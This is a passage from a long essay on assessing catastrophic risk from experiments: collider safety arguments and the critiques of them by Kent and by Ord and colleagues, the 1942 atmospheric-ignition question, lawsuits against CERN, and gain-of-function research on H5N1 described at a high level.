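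The cosmic-ray argument would be harder to extend to a more powerful successor to the LHC. The Scientific Policy Committee warned in 2008 that the white-dwarf argument "would need further work" for much higher energies. CERN has been studying a larger ring that could eventually collide protons at around 100 TeV. The cosmic-ray energy needed to match a collider rises with the square of the collision energy, so going from the LHC's 14 TeV to 100 TeV multiplies it by about 50, to 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts. Cosmic rays above that energy are roughly 2,500 times rarer than those that match the LHC.

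That might leave enough cosmic rays if they were protons. An iron nucleus would need 56 times as much energy, about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, which is around the highest astronomers have recorded. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano thought the evidence increasingly favoured protons. Since then, the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has found that heavier nuclei become more common at the highest energies. This doesn't affect the white-dwarf argument for the LHC, which already allowed for the possibility that all the cosmic rays were iron. For a 100 TeV machine, physicists would have to recalculate how many natural collisions still count.

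## How small a risk must be, and whether a calculation can show it

The Brookhaven reviewers gave numerical estimates of the risk from their collider but did not say what level of risk would be acceptable. Physicists had faced the same question in 1942, when some wondered whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley that a fission bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat more air and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, his superior on the bomb project. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely.

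Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the first bomb test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that they compared the energy fusion would produce in hot air with the energy the air would lose as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The burning could spread only if production exceeded loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed a generous rate based on the size of the nuclei. Losses still exceeded production at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the rate in the 1950s and found it was lower than the three had assumed.

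The report calculated a safety margin, not a probability. A probability would have required an estimate of how likely the assumptions were to be wrong, and by how much, which the report didn't attempt. It conceded a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) found nothing in the report from which anyone could derive a probability.

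In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck nevertheless attached a probability to the story. She reported in a Sunday magazine that Compton had decided to stop the bomb if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

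It isn't clear that Compton ever said this. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected a story that made him look reckless. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. Bethe had also told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Compton never saw the calculations. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth as large. Despite these doubts, the story is why a proposed measure of the chance of losing control of advanced AI is called the "Compton constant".

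Bethe later insisted that ignition was "simply impossible" and that probabilities had nothing to do with it. Just after the war he had been a little more guarded. Bethe (1946) wrote that atomic bombs were safe by "enormous margins" and that the stars supported this conclusion. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, at temperatures about 20 times higher than a bomb would produce in its surroundings, and those elements have not burned away. This is an early version of the cosmic-ray argument. Bethe treated it as supplementary because astronomers' knowledge of the temperatures inside stars came from theory. He also wanted a new assessment before anyone tested a much improved bomb.

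The Livermore weapons laboratory assessed the risk in 1975, after a magazine article revived the fear. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, with most of the reaction rates set at ten to a thousand times their measured values. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. It stopped even sooner in a model sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily. A wide margin under exaggerated assumptions is better evidence than a figure like Compton's, because a small mistake can't reverse the conclusion.

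### What a small bound still allows

Collider reviewers did produce numbers, and Kent's complaint was about how they interpreted them. Dar and colleagues had called their supernova bound for ten years of running RHIC, 2 × 10⁻⁸, "safe and stringent". About six billion people were alive at the time, so Kent multiplied:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 deaths

The lunar bound for collisions at RHIC's energy, 10⁻⁵, allowed an expected loss of 60,000 lives.

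Kent's figure of 120 deaths is the expected toll if RHIC's risk of killing everyone is at the upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, not a prediction. The true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is right. His test for a bound is whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk was exactly that high. If we wouldn't, the bound isn't enough by itself, though it may still be useful alongside other evidence. Kent thought it obvious that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. On the usual assumptions of risk analysis, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, because people dislike gambles and because N deaths at once are at least N times as bad as one.

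Alvaro De Rújula, who wrote the supernova paper with Dar and led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. His reaction is understandable, because for any one person 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about an American's chance of being killed by a shark in a given year, which few people worry about. But a government deciding for six billion people has to consider all of them, and a collider catastrophe, unlike a shark attack, could kill them all at once.

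### The claim the reviewers withdrew

The first version of the Brookhaven review had gone further than Dar and colleagues. In it, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the Moon's survival left "a comfortable margin of error" even in two of the less favourable cases, for which their bounds were then one in 50,000 and one in 10,000. A bound of one in 10,000 allows an expected loss of 600,000 lives. Jaffe and colleagues also described the supernova bound as a hundred million times below the value required for safety. That value was the one at which RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average during its lifetime, which means a 63% chance of making at least one.

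Kent later offered a guess about why four distinguished physicists wrote this. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high probability of disaster, which makes the argument look overwhelming. But if the probability were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping, so its survival is hardly any evidence against a risk of that size.

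After Kent's criticism, the reviewers issued a second version without the reassuring phrases. They also tightened the lunar bounds tenfold and accepted that the bounds could fail under some pessimistic assumptions. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but he was troubled that, as far as he knew, Brookhaven had not tried to get approval again or to tell the public that the case had changed. As he understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

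Kent is less fair about what the original said. He writes that the reviewers' reliance on theory alone "is not the case that was originally made". But in the first version, the reviewers said plainly that the bounds from the Moon and stars were not central to the argument for safety. They also declined to set an acceptable limit on risk, a disclaimer Kent presents as part of the revision. The reviewers contradicted themselves within one document, first refusing to judge what risk was acceptable and then judging the risk comfortable. Officials would probably have made the same decision if asked for approval again, but they would have known that they were trusting a theory.

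### From nuclear waste to 10⁻¹⁵

For a stricter standard, Kent turned to the rules for burying nuclear waste. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm from a disposal site until it was below one in a million a year. A typical accident of the kind covered would kill about five people. The tolerated expected loss is therefore about 5 × 10⁻⁶ lives a year. Spreading this over the world's population gives the equivalent limit for a catastrophe that kills everyone:

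5 × 10⁻⁶ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

The supernova bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, two million times too high.

Kent's limit is strict almost entirely because it counts how many people would die. The board's figures apply to the individuals most at risk from a site, so they can also be read as a limit on each person's risk. On that reading, a one-in-a-million annual chance of the end of the world would be just tolerable, and the supernova bound would be 500 times lower than the limit. Kent's reading makes more sense for a catastrophe, since hardly anyone would set the same limit on the chance of killing five people as on the chance of killing everyone. But the board wrote its rule for waste sites, where engineers can lower the risk by choosing better rock or a better container. It did not consider what should have to be shown before an experiment whose risk can't be lowered in this way.

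Kent then considered people not yet born. If ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, with lifespans of 100 years, a catastrophe now would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is ten million times the number alive, and counting those lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²² a year. Kent recognised that counting them was controversial, because it isn't clear who suffers the loss if future people never exist.

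Officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a much looser standard, which Kent calls the asteroid test. An asteroid big enough to threaten human extinction hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and may have a one-in-ten chance of causing it. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below the natural one, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that we don't usually accept avoidable deaths because unavoidable ones are more common. Everyone alive will die of something within about 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable, since people are working on ways to deflect asteroids.

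### When the argument is wrong

Whatever the limit, somebody has to show that the risk is below it. Ord and colleagues argue that a calculation alone can't do this when the limit is very low, because the chance that the underlying argument is flawed may be much larger than the probability it produces.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either A is true or it isn't, so the chance of X is the chance that X happens and the argument is sound, plus the chance that X happens and the argument is flawed. Writing each part as a conditional probability gives

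P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it is one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand arguments this convincing has a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a better calculation within the same argument would barely lower it. If the reported figure were one in a trillion, the risk would still be about one in a million.

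Ord and colleagues collected rough evidence on how often scientific arguments are wrong. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about six papers in every 100,000, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get a drug dose wrong 1–2% of the time. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, which is 150,000 times the bound the argument produced.

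Kent's own paper is an example. For more than a decade, its figure for the weakest lunar bound was twice the correct value, until a reader queried it and Kent corrected it in 2015.

Wrong arithmetic is the easiest flaw to find. An argument can also apply a good theory through a bad model. In 1954 Los Alamos, which had earlier correctly ruled out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Sometimes the theory itself is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was warming it.

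These error rates aren't directly the chance of disaster, since most mistakes don't change the conclusion. Kent's doubled figure, for example, made no difference to his argument. P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is harder to choose. In the example above, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the total from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹, and there is no data for choosing between the two values.

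Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives and that the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it.

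That seems too pessimistic, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't make the disaster likely. Even if Giddings and Mangano had miscalculated how fast black holes grow in white dwarfs, a black hole would be dangerous only if the right kind of extra dimensions existed and it didn't evaporate. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all that far below 0.15%, but that estimate would rest on a second safety argument, which could also be wrong.

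### Adding arguments

A second argument helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. In the one-in-a-billion example, suppose an independent argument reaches the same conclusion and also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term of the formula drops from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. If instead one in ten of the flaws in the first argument would also invalidate the second, the term drops only to 10⁻⁷.

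Ord and colleagues praised the work on black holes for this reason. Giddings and Mangano's first two arguments, about evaporation and electric charge, rely on similar physics, so they could fail together. The argument from white dwarfs adds more assurance because it assumes that both have failed. Kent similarly warned that theory and observation were not independent in the case of strangelets, because the bounds from the Moon and stars also relied on theory.

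The formula also applies to its inventors' own argument, as they acknowledge. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise a risk estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

A more serious objection is that this way of thinking forbids everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. That reply works for pencils but is harder to apply to colliders, because critics had described a mechanism and physicists had to say how implausible it was. Kent replied that more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious first series of experiments, could have tightened the bounds for RHIC considerably,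 and that if a consistent policy did turn out to make ordinary life impossible, there would be time to reconsider it then.

### Counting the benefits

Kent concentrates on the possible harm from a collider, as do Ord and colleagues. Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, tried to include the benefits as well in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed, for illustration, that RHIC had a one-in-ten-million chance of causing it each year, which gave an expected cost of $60 million a year. He guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year. Subtracting construction and running costs left a modest net gain, and subtracting the expected cost of extinction turned that into a small loss.

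The method makes the trade-off explicit, but the answer depends on guesses. Valuing extinction at $600 trillion puts each of six billion lives at $100,000, when American regulators were using figures in the millions. The assumed probability matters even more. RHIC would pass easily at the supernova bound, where the expected cost is $1.2 million a year, but would fail badly at the lunar bound of 10⁻⁵ over ten years, where it is $600 million a year. Kent had already pointed out that the benefits are hard to estimate too, since basic research might lead to enormous benefits, or harms, that nobody can foresee.

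He also insisted that benefits may justify taking a risk but can't make it negligible, a distinction that a cost-benefit analysis can blur. The laboratories had told the public that the risk was negligible. If they had said instead that it was worth taking, people who expected no benefit from the physics could have asked why they should share the danger.

### Limits agreed in advance

Kent proposed that society agree on acceptable limits before a risky experiment comes up, and that researchers find out well in advance whether the experiment can meet them. The debate should include experts with no stake in the work. The table applies three possible limits to three of the bounds for RHIC.

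| Bound on the risk over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound | Below Compton's three in a million? | Below one expected death? | Below 10⁻¹⁵ a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, lower-energy collisions: 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supernovae: 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 | Yes | No | No |
| Moon, collisions at RHIC's energy: 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 | No | No | No |

With a limit of one expected death, the decision would have depended on whether lower-energy collisions between iron nuclei were a fair substitute for RHIC's collisions between gold nuclei. The reviewers thought they were, on theoretical grounds. An outside panel would have had to decide whether to believe them, so applying an agreed limit would still have required judgement.

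No observation available in 1999 could have shown that the risk from RHIC was below Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, so the case would have had to rest on theory alone. Suppose the theoretical argument had a one-in-a-million chance of being flawed, which is lower than any error rate Ord and colleagues found. By the formula, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would still have to be below one in a billion, and it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate that. A panel applying Kent's limit would therefore have had to stop RHIC, probably needlessly, since the theory was almost certainly right.

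A looser limit would probably have let the machine run, but it would have changed the review. The review could not have called a risk of one in 10,000 comfortable if an agreed limit had been stricter than that. Physicists would also have known years earlier which bounds were too weak, while there was still time to improve them. The European limit on releases from Mars samples works this way, although it is easier to apply because engineers can build a better seal, whereas physicists can only look for better evidence about whether strangelets exist.

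Experts with no stake are also hard to find. Few people outside particle physics can check a calculation about strangelets, and Kent himself thanks CERN for supporting his work. Ord and colleagues suggest using the bias instead, by having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real.

If Compton ever set a limit, he at least did so before the test. But he helped run the bomb project himself, and nobody had calculated a probability to compare with the limit.

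## Who reviewed the colliders, and what the courts decided

Neither collider needed an outside regulator to accept its safety argument before it started. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, imagines a Worldwide Accelerator Safety Administration whose standards a court could have enforced, but nothing like it existed.

The power to stop the colliders lay with their owners. The US Department of Energy owns Brookhaven and could have refused to let RHIC run. CERN answers to a Council of its member states, which numbered 20 in 2008. Each state has one vote and a simple majority decides most questions, so 11 governments could have kept the LHC switched off.

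### The laboratories' own reviewers

Brookhaven's director commissioned the 1999 review, and CERN's management commissioned both LHC reviews. Ellis and colleagues describe the 2003 group as independent experts. Their own 2008 group was much closer to CERN, and four of its five members were theorists there. Johnson writes that all five came from CERN's Theory Division, and the title page lists them there, but a note gives the permanent address of the fifth, Igor Tkachev, as the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow.

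One of the four, Michelangelo Mangano, had written the main black-hole paper with Steven Giddings, so he helped review his own work. Giddings was not a CERN employee, but while working on the paper he was expecting a visiting position there that CERN had already approved.

CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the Council, then assessed the 2008 report. None of its five reviewers had written the report, and one, Gerard 't Hooft, had a Nobel Prize in physics. This was a real second review, although CERN's own advisers carried it out. The wording grew stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", Ellis and colleagues wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger", and the committee called the case for safety "proof".

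By then CERN had stopped giving probabilities. Kent had shown that a critic could multiply an upper bound on the probability of disaster by the world's population to get an upper bound on expected deaths. In 2007 CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero, not very small. Ellis replied "Absolutely" when an audience member praised him for never saying the word "probability" in a 2008 talk at CERN.

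CERN had some reason to call the risk zero, because people often mistake an upper bound for an estimate. But zero is also inaccurate, and it leaves outsiders without the figure they need to compare with an agreed limit.

Ellis's later description of the reviews as "a foregone conclusion" fits this attitude. In the same sentence he said that the community could still expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were sound. So he thought CERN owed people an explanation, but he didn't expect the reviews to change anyone's mind at the laboratory. Insiders can give that explanation, but an inspection that might stop the machine needs people who are free to conclude that it is unsafe.

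Governments could get advice elsewhere. Lübbert's *Das LHC-Projekt am CERN* (2008) examined the black-hole question for the German parliament's research service. The service's papers don't represent parliament's official view, and this one could not have delayed the LHC.

### Why nobody could sue CERN at home

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation created by a treaty in 1953. Its agreements with Switzerland and France, whose border the LHC crosses, protect it from legal process. They also make its buildings and archives inviolable, so the authorities can't simply enter the site or seize documents. A later protocol gives CERN immunity in its member states' courts for its official activities.

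States usually grant such immunities so that no single host country can control an organisation that belongs to all of them. CERN's immunity meant that people living near the LHC could not sue it in their own courts. When a German woman living in Zurich sued there in 2008, the Swiss court dismissed the case because of the immunity, without considering the physics.

In exchange for immunity, CERN has to provide some other way of settling disputes. The Swiss agreement requires only "appropriate methods", while the French one requires arbitration for disputes that aren't about contracts. In 2009 Johnson knew of no opponent who had asked for arbitration, and suspected that arbitration would be pointless because CERN would control the procedure.

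### The lawsuit in Hawaii

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who said they lived in Hawaii, sued CERN and its American partners: the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and Fermilab, a physics laboratory. They claimed that the LHC might destroy the Earth by making strangelets, black holes or magnetic monopoles, which are hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole. Wagner had also gone to court over RHIC in 1999.

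The judge had to decide whether the project fell under the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law that requires an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), courts consider how much of a project the government pays for and how much control it has. The United States had contributed $531 million of the LHC's $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and in an earlier case 10% had not been enough. The United States was also only an observer on the CERN Council, with no vote.

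The judge, Helen Gillmor, therefore dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction on 26 September 2008, without ruling on the physics. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" but belonged in the political process. That was little help to the plaintiffs, because only European governments had votes on the LHC.

The same law would have been much easier to apply at Brookhaven, where the federal government owned the laboratory. But even there, a successful plaintiff could only have made officials write an impact statement, because the law requires an agency to study a project's consequences but leaves it free to go ahead afterwards.

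Gillmor accepted a brief from three physicists, including Frank Wilczek, one of the four Brookhaven reviewers of 1999. Physicists filed a second brief on appeal. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), the advocacy group behind the second brief, they did so because they believed the plaintiffs had misread the first as supporting the lawsuit. In it, they argued that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case.

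The Ninth Circuit judges agreed in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), holding that a plaintiff needs a "credible threat of harm" and that Wagner had only a speculative fear. They added that the United States did not control the LHC and that the plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would not have affected the collider's operation.

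The judges called the harm speculative without examining the safety reports. This matters for any hazard that has never been observed, because a plaintiff can't cite a past case and would have to show from theory alone that the threat was credible. But these judges ended the case before anyone had argued about the theory in court.

Johnson argues that a court in Illinois would have had jurisdiction over CERN. CERN's treaty immunities don't apply in the United States, and Fermilab, near Chicago, was to process a share of the LHC's data. *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World* (Conflict of Laws, 2008) also points out that Gillmor's ruling concerned the limited powers of federal courts and didn't rule out a suit in state court. An Illinois judge might have agreed to hear the case, but would have had trouble enforcing an order against a machine under the Swiss border.

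### Strasbourg and the German courts

Critics also asked the European Court of Human Rights to halt the start of the LHC while it considered their complaint. The court refused within three days, according to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*. Johnson reports that the refusal came in a short email without reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the physics influenced the decision.

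The woman who had sued in Zurich got further in Germany, where she asked the courts to make the government use its place on the CERN Council to seek a cap on the LHC's energy, at a level older machines had already reached. Even if she had won, Germany would have had only one of the Council's 20 votes. Two administrative courts refused her an urgent order in 2008, and she took the case to the constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010).

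Its judges held that the state has a duty to protect life, and that the worse the possible harm, the lower the probability that triggers this duty. If an experiment might cause apocalyptic harm, that outcome must be "practically excluded" by the current state of science and technology. The judges set no numerical threshold, and they accepted that some uncertainty lies beyond present knowledge and that everyone in a technological society has to live with it.

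But the judges rejected her complaint as inadmissible because she had not shown that there was a danger for the state to protect her from. A complainant has to give a coherent account of how the harm could happen, one that addresses the arguments against it and meets a reasonable professional standard. Hers relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out. She could not simply demand that the government prove her wrong, however large the feared disaster. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, anyone could block any research by inventing a suitable warning.

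This is a practical answer to Pascal's mugging. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability a critic has to show, but the critic still has to describe a plausible mechanism. The judges contrasted the case with earlier ones about nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill and the dispute was about containing it.

The test's weakness is that it depends on what experts believe at the time. In 2000, someone warning about black holes at the LHC would probably have failed it. A year later, theorists showed that the collider might produce them.

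*German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), a news report on the decision, quotes the court as saying that "overwhelming scientific opinion" saw no danger. The judges were describing the state of the debate, not ruling on the physics, and they said that courts could not settle a scientific controversy. They reviewed whether the government had considered the defensible scientific views and made a responsible assessment, and found that it had. They left open whether Germany has any duty to protect people from an international organisation it belongs to.

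In 2012 the higher administrative court in Münster rejected the woman's claim again. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a statement from the state's justice ministry that a hazard was impossible in view of CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports. This court came closer than the others to ruling on the physics, and it relied on reports that the collider's operator had commissioned.

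### What Johnson would have judges ask

Johnson thinks courts could do better, though he sees three difficulties. The first is finding experts with no stake in the answer. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and the anthropologist Sharon Traweek found that the rest of the field was a close community whose members mostly knew one another or wanted to.

The second difficulty is that a safety argument may depend on the science the experiment is meant to test. The 2003 review relied on Hawking radiation, which the LHC might have revealed. This criticism applies less to the 2008 work, because Giddings and Mangano did not rely on the radiation and considered different numbers of extra dimensions separately.

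The third is an error in the argument, which can be far more likely than the disaster. In a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson explains in a note that this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would survive if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. It isn't the chance of a disaster, and a mistake in the reasoning is far more likely than one in 10⁴⁰.

Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and institutions behind the argument. They would ask whether the assessors' careers depend on the answer, how the organisation's culture, internal politics and balance of power affect what its members are willing to say, and how many judgement calls the argument involves. The number of judgement calls matters because bias can affect each assumption in a long chain, whereas no amount of bias will make someone believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

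He would also compare what experts say about their own projects with what they say about other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall, who supported the LHC, wrote that the financial crisis showed how experts neglect unlikely events and have conflicts of interest. Randall was still content to rely on experts about black holes, but admitted not quite knowing how to deal with the limits of relying on them.

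A judge can weigh evidence of this kind without understanding quantum gravity. For example, one of the LHC's magnet units broke apart in a test in 2007 because its designers at Fermilab had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. This is a good reason not to assume that several rounds of expert review would catch an error in the white-dwarf calculation, though it doesn't show that there is one.

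American courts sometimes stop an activity because of harm it might cause. In 1946 an appeals court sided with a railway that feared a coal mine would cause landslides onto its track. The lower court had thought a fatal slide too improbable, but the appeal judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson considers the case highly relevant to the LHC, but it is less relevant than it looks because everyone knew that undermined hillsides can slide. The German judges drew the same distinction when they set aside the nuclear cases.

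Johnson's questions would also count against almost any ambitious experiment, since the people who understand it best usually work on it and the reasoning is usually complicated. A judge can use the questions to decide how far to trust a safety review, but in the 2017 chapter Johnson doesn't say how much distrust would justify stopping the machine.

### The case for leaving it to physicists

Many physicists would say that judges should not rule on collider safety at all, since a judge who can't follow the calculation can only choose which expert to believe, and might halt valuable research because a critic sounded alarming. The German judges largely agreed, and added that physicists disagree so often that experiments would be impossible if every unrefuted theory could stop one.

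A court can rule on a collider case without choosing between two theories. The German judges checked whether the government had done its job, which is a more manageable task. They could also have asked whether anyone independent of CERN had checked the calculations for the government. None of the courts tried that, so these cases can't show whether it would have worked.

Supporters of the laboratories also doubt that outsiders know enough to contribute, and some clearly didn't. Even Rainer Plaga, a trained astrophysicist, misquoted Giddings and Mangano by dropping the word "or" from "conservative or 'worst case' assumption", and had to correct it. But Kent, who sat on none of the review panels, made criticisms that led the Brookhaven reviewers to withdraw some of their claims. Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the survivorship problem, which the official reviewers had overlooked. There were more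 useful outside experts than either Johnson or the laboratories' supporters suggest, though no laboratory or court had appointed them.

The laboratories could fairly reply that Kent and the others were able to check their work because they had published everything. Publication exposed mistakes, but it didn't oblige anyone to respond. Johnson points out that Giddings and Mangano answered Plaga's argument about radiation but ignored a second, about their assumptions on black hole size.

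Outside researchers also need time to check published arguments about risk. The 2008 review appeared in June, and the first beam went round the LHC in September. Casadio, Fabi and Harms published their independent check of Plaga's scenario in 2009, before the first collisions that November. They had time only because an electrical fault had damaged 53 magnet units and delayed the collisions by more than a year.

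## Gain-of-function research: accident records, risk estimates and changing rules

The American judges who called a collider disaster speculative had no smaller accident of the same kind to consider. A judge hearing a case about gain-of-function research would have more evidence. Laboratory workers have caught the microbes they were studying, and some have died. Natural pandemics show how much harm a new virus can do. The 1918 influenza killed around 50 million people, by the usual estimate.

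A successful gain-of-function experiment can itself create the hazard. A virologist who wants to know whether a bird virus could spread among mammals may have to make one that does. By contrast, NASA worried that astronauts might pick up a lunar microbe by accident, and the collider's critics worried that it might make a strangelet as a by-product.

### The H5N1 studies of 2011

H5N1 is a bird flu that first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997. By 2011 about 60% of people with confirmed infections had died, although the death rate among all infected people was probably lower because doctors miss mild cases. The virus rarely spread between people, and some virologists thought it would never do so easily.

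Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each found that a few genetic changes let a virus carrying H5N1's main surface protein spread through the air between ferrets. This was useful to know because it meant natural H5N1 might be closer to causing a pandemic than it looked. None of the ferrets that caught the altered viruses through the air died, but ferrets are an imperfect stand-in for people, so nobody knew how the viruses would behave in a human population.

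A little epidemiology explains the alarm. Let R be the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is below 1, an outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, then in one simple model the chance that a single infection grows into a large outbreak is

1 − 1/R

which is one in three for R = 1.5 and 60% for R = 2.5. For natural H5N1 in humans, R was close to zero, so a laboratory infection would have endangered the worker and perhaps a few relatives. If the altered viruses spread among people as they did among ferrets, the same accident could start a pandemic.

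People also worried that someone might copy the work. The US government asked its panel of outside biosecurity advisers whether journals should publish it. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale and more than a dozen colleagues on the panel first recommended removing some details. This proved unworkable, and a few months later they had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They chose to publish everything, and both papers appeared in 2012.

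H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped this work and resumed it in January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. They could restart when they chose because no outside body had imposed the halt.

Supporters said the findings showed health agencies which changes to watch for in wild viruses. Critics replied that a virus might gain the same ability through different genetic changes, and that vaccine makers could prepare for H5N1 without a transmissible version. Both the benefits and the harms were hard to quantify.

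### Accidents on record

In 2003, a student in a Singapore laboratory caught SARS, a coronavirus disease, from West Nile virus samples that the student didn't know were contaminated. In 2004, workers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS and it spread to people outside the institute, including one worker's mother, who died. Health officials contained both incidents before they became larger outbreaks.

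In 1977 an H1N1 influenza strain appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world, mostly infecting people under about 26. It was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, which older people had already been exposed to. A virus circulating in nature would have mutated a great deal in more than 20 years, so most scientists who have studied the strain think it came from a frozen stock. It may have escaped from a laboratory, but Rozo and Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial or a deliberate test infection was more likely. In each of these explanations, people released an old virus, and there is no evidence that anyone had made it more dangerous.

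The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. In 2025 an expert group convened by the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided data the group had requested. The CIA said that year, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. Other American agencies have disagreed with one another, and Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that lawmakers were still arguing about the origin last July. Proof of a leak would not by itself settle the argument over gain-of-function research, since laboratories also store and study natural viruses.

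### A range from thousands of deaths to none in the life of the universe

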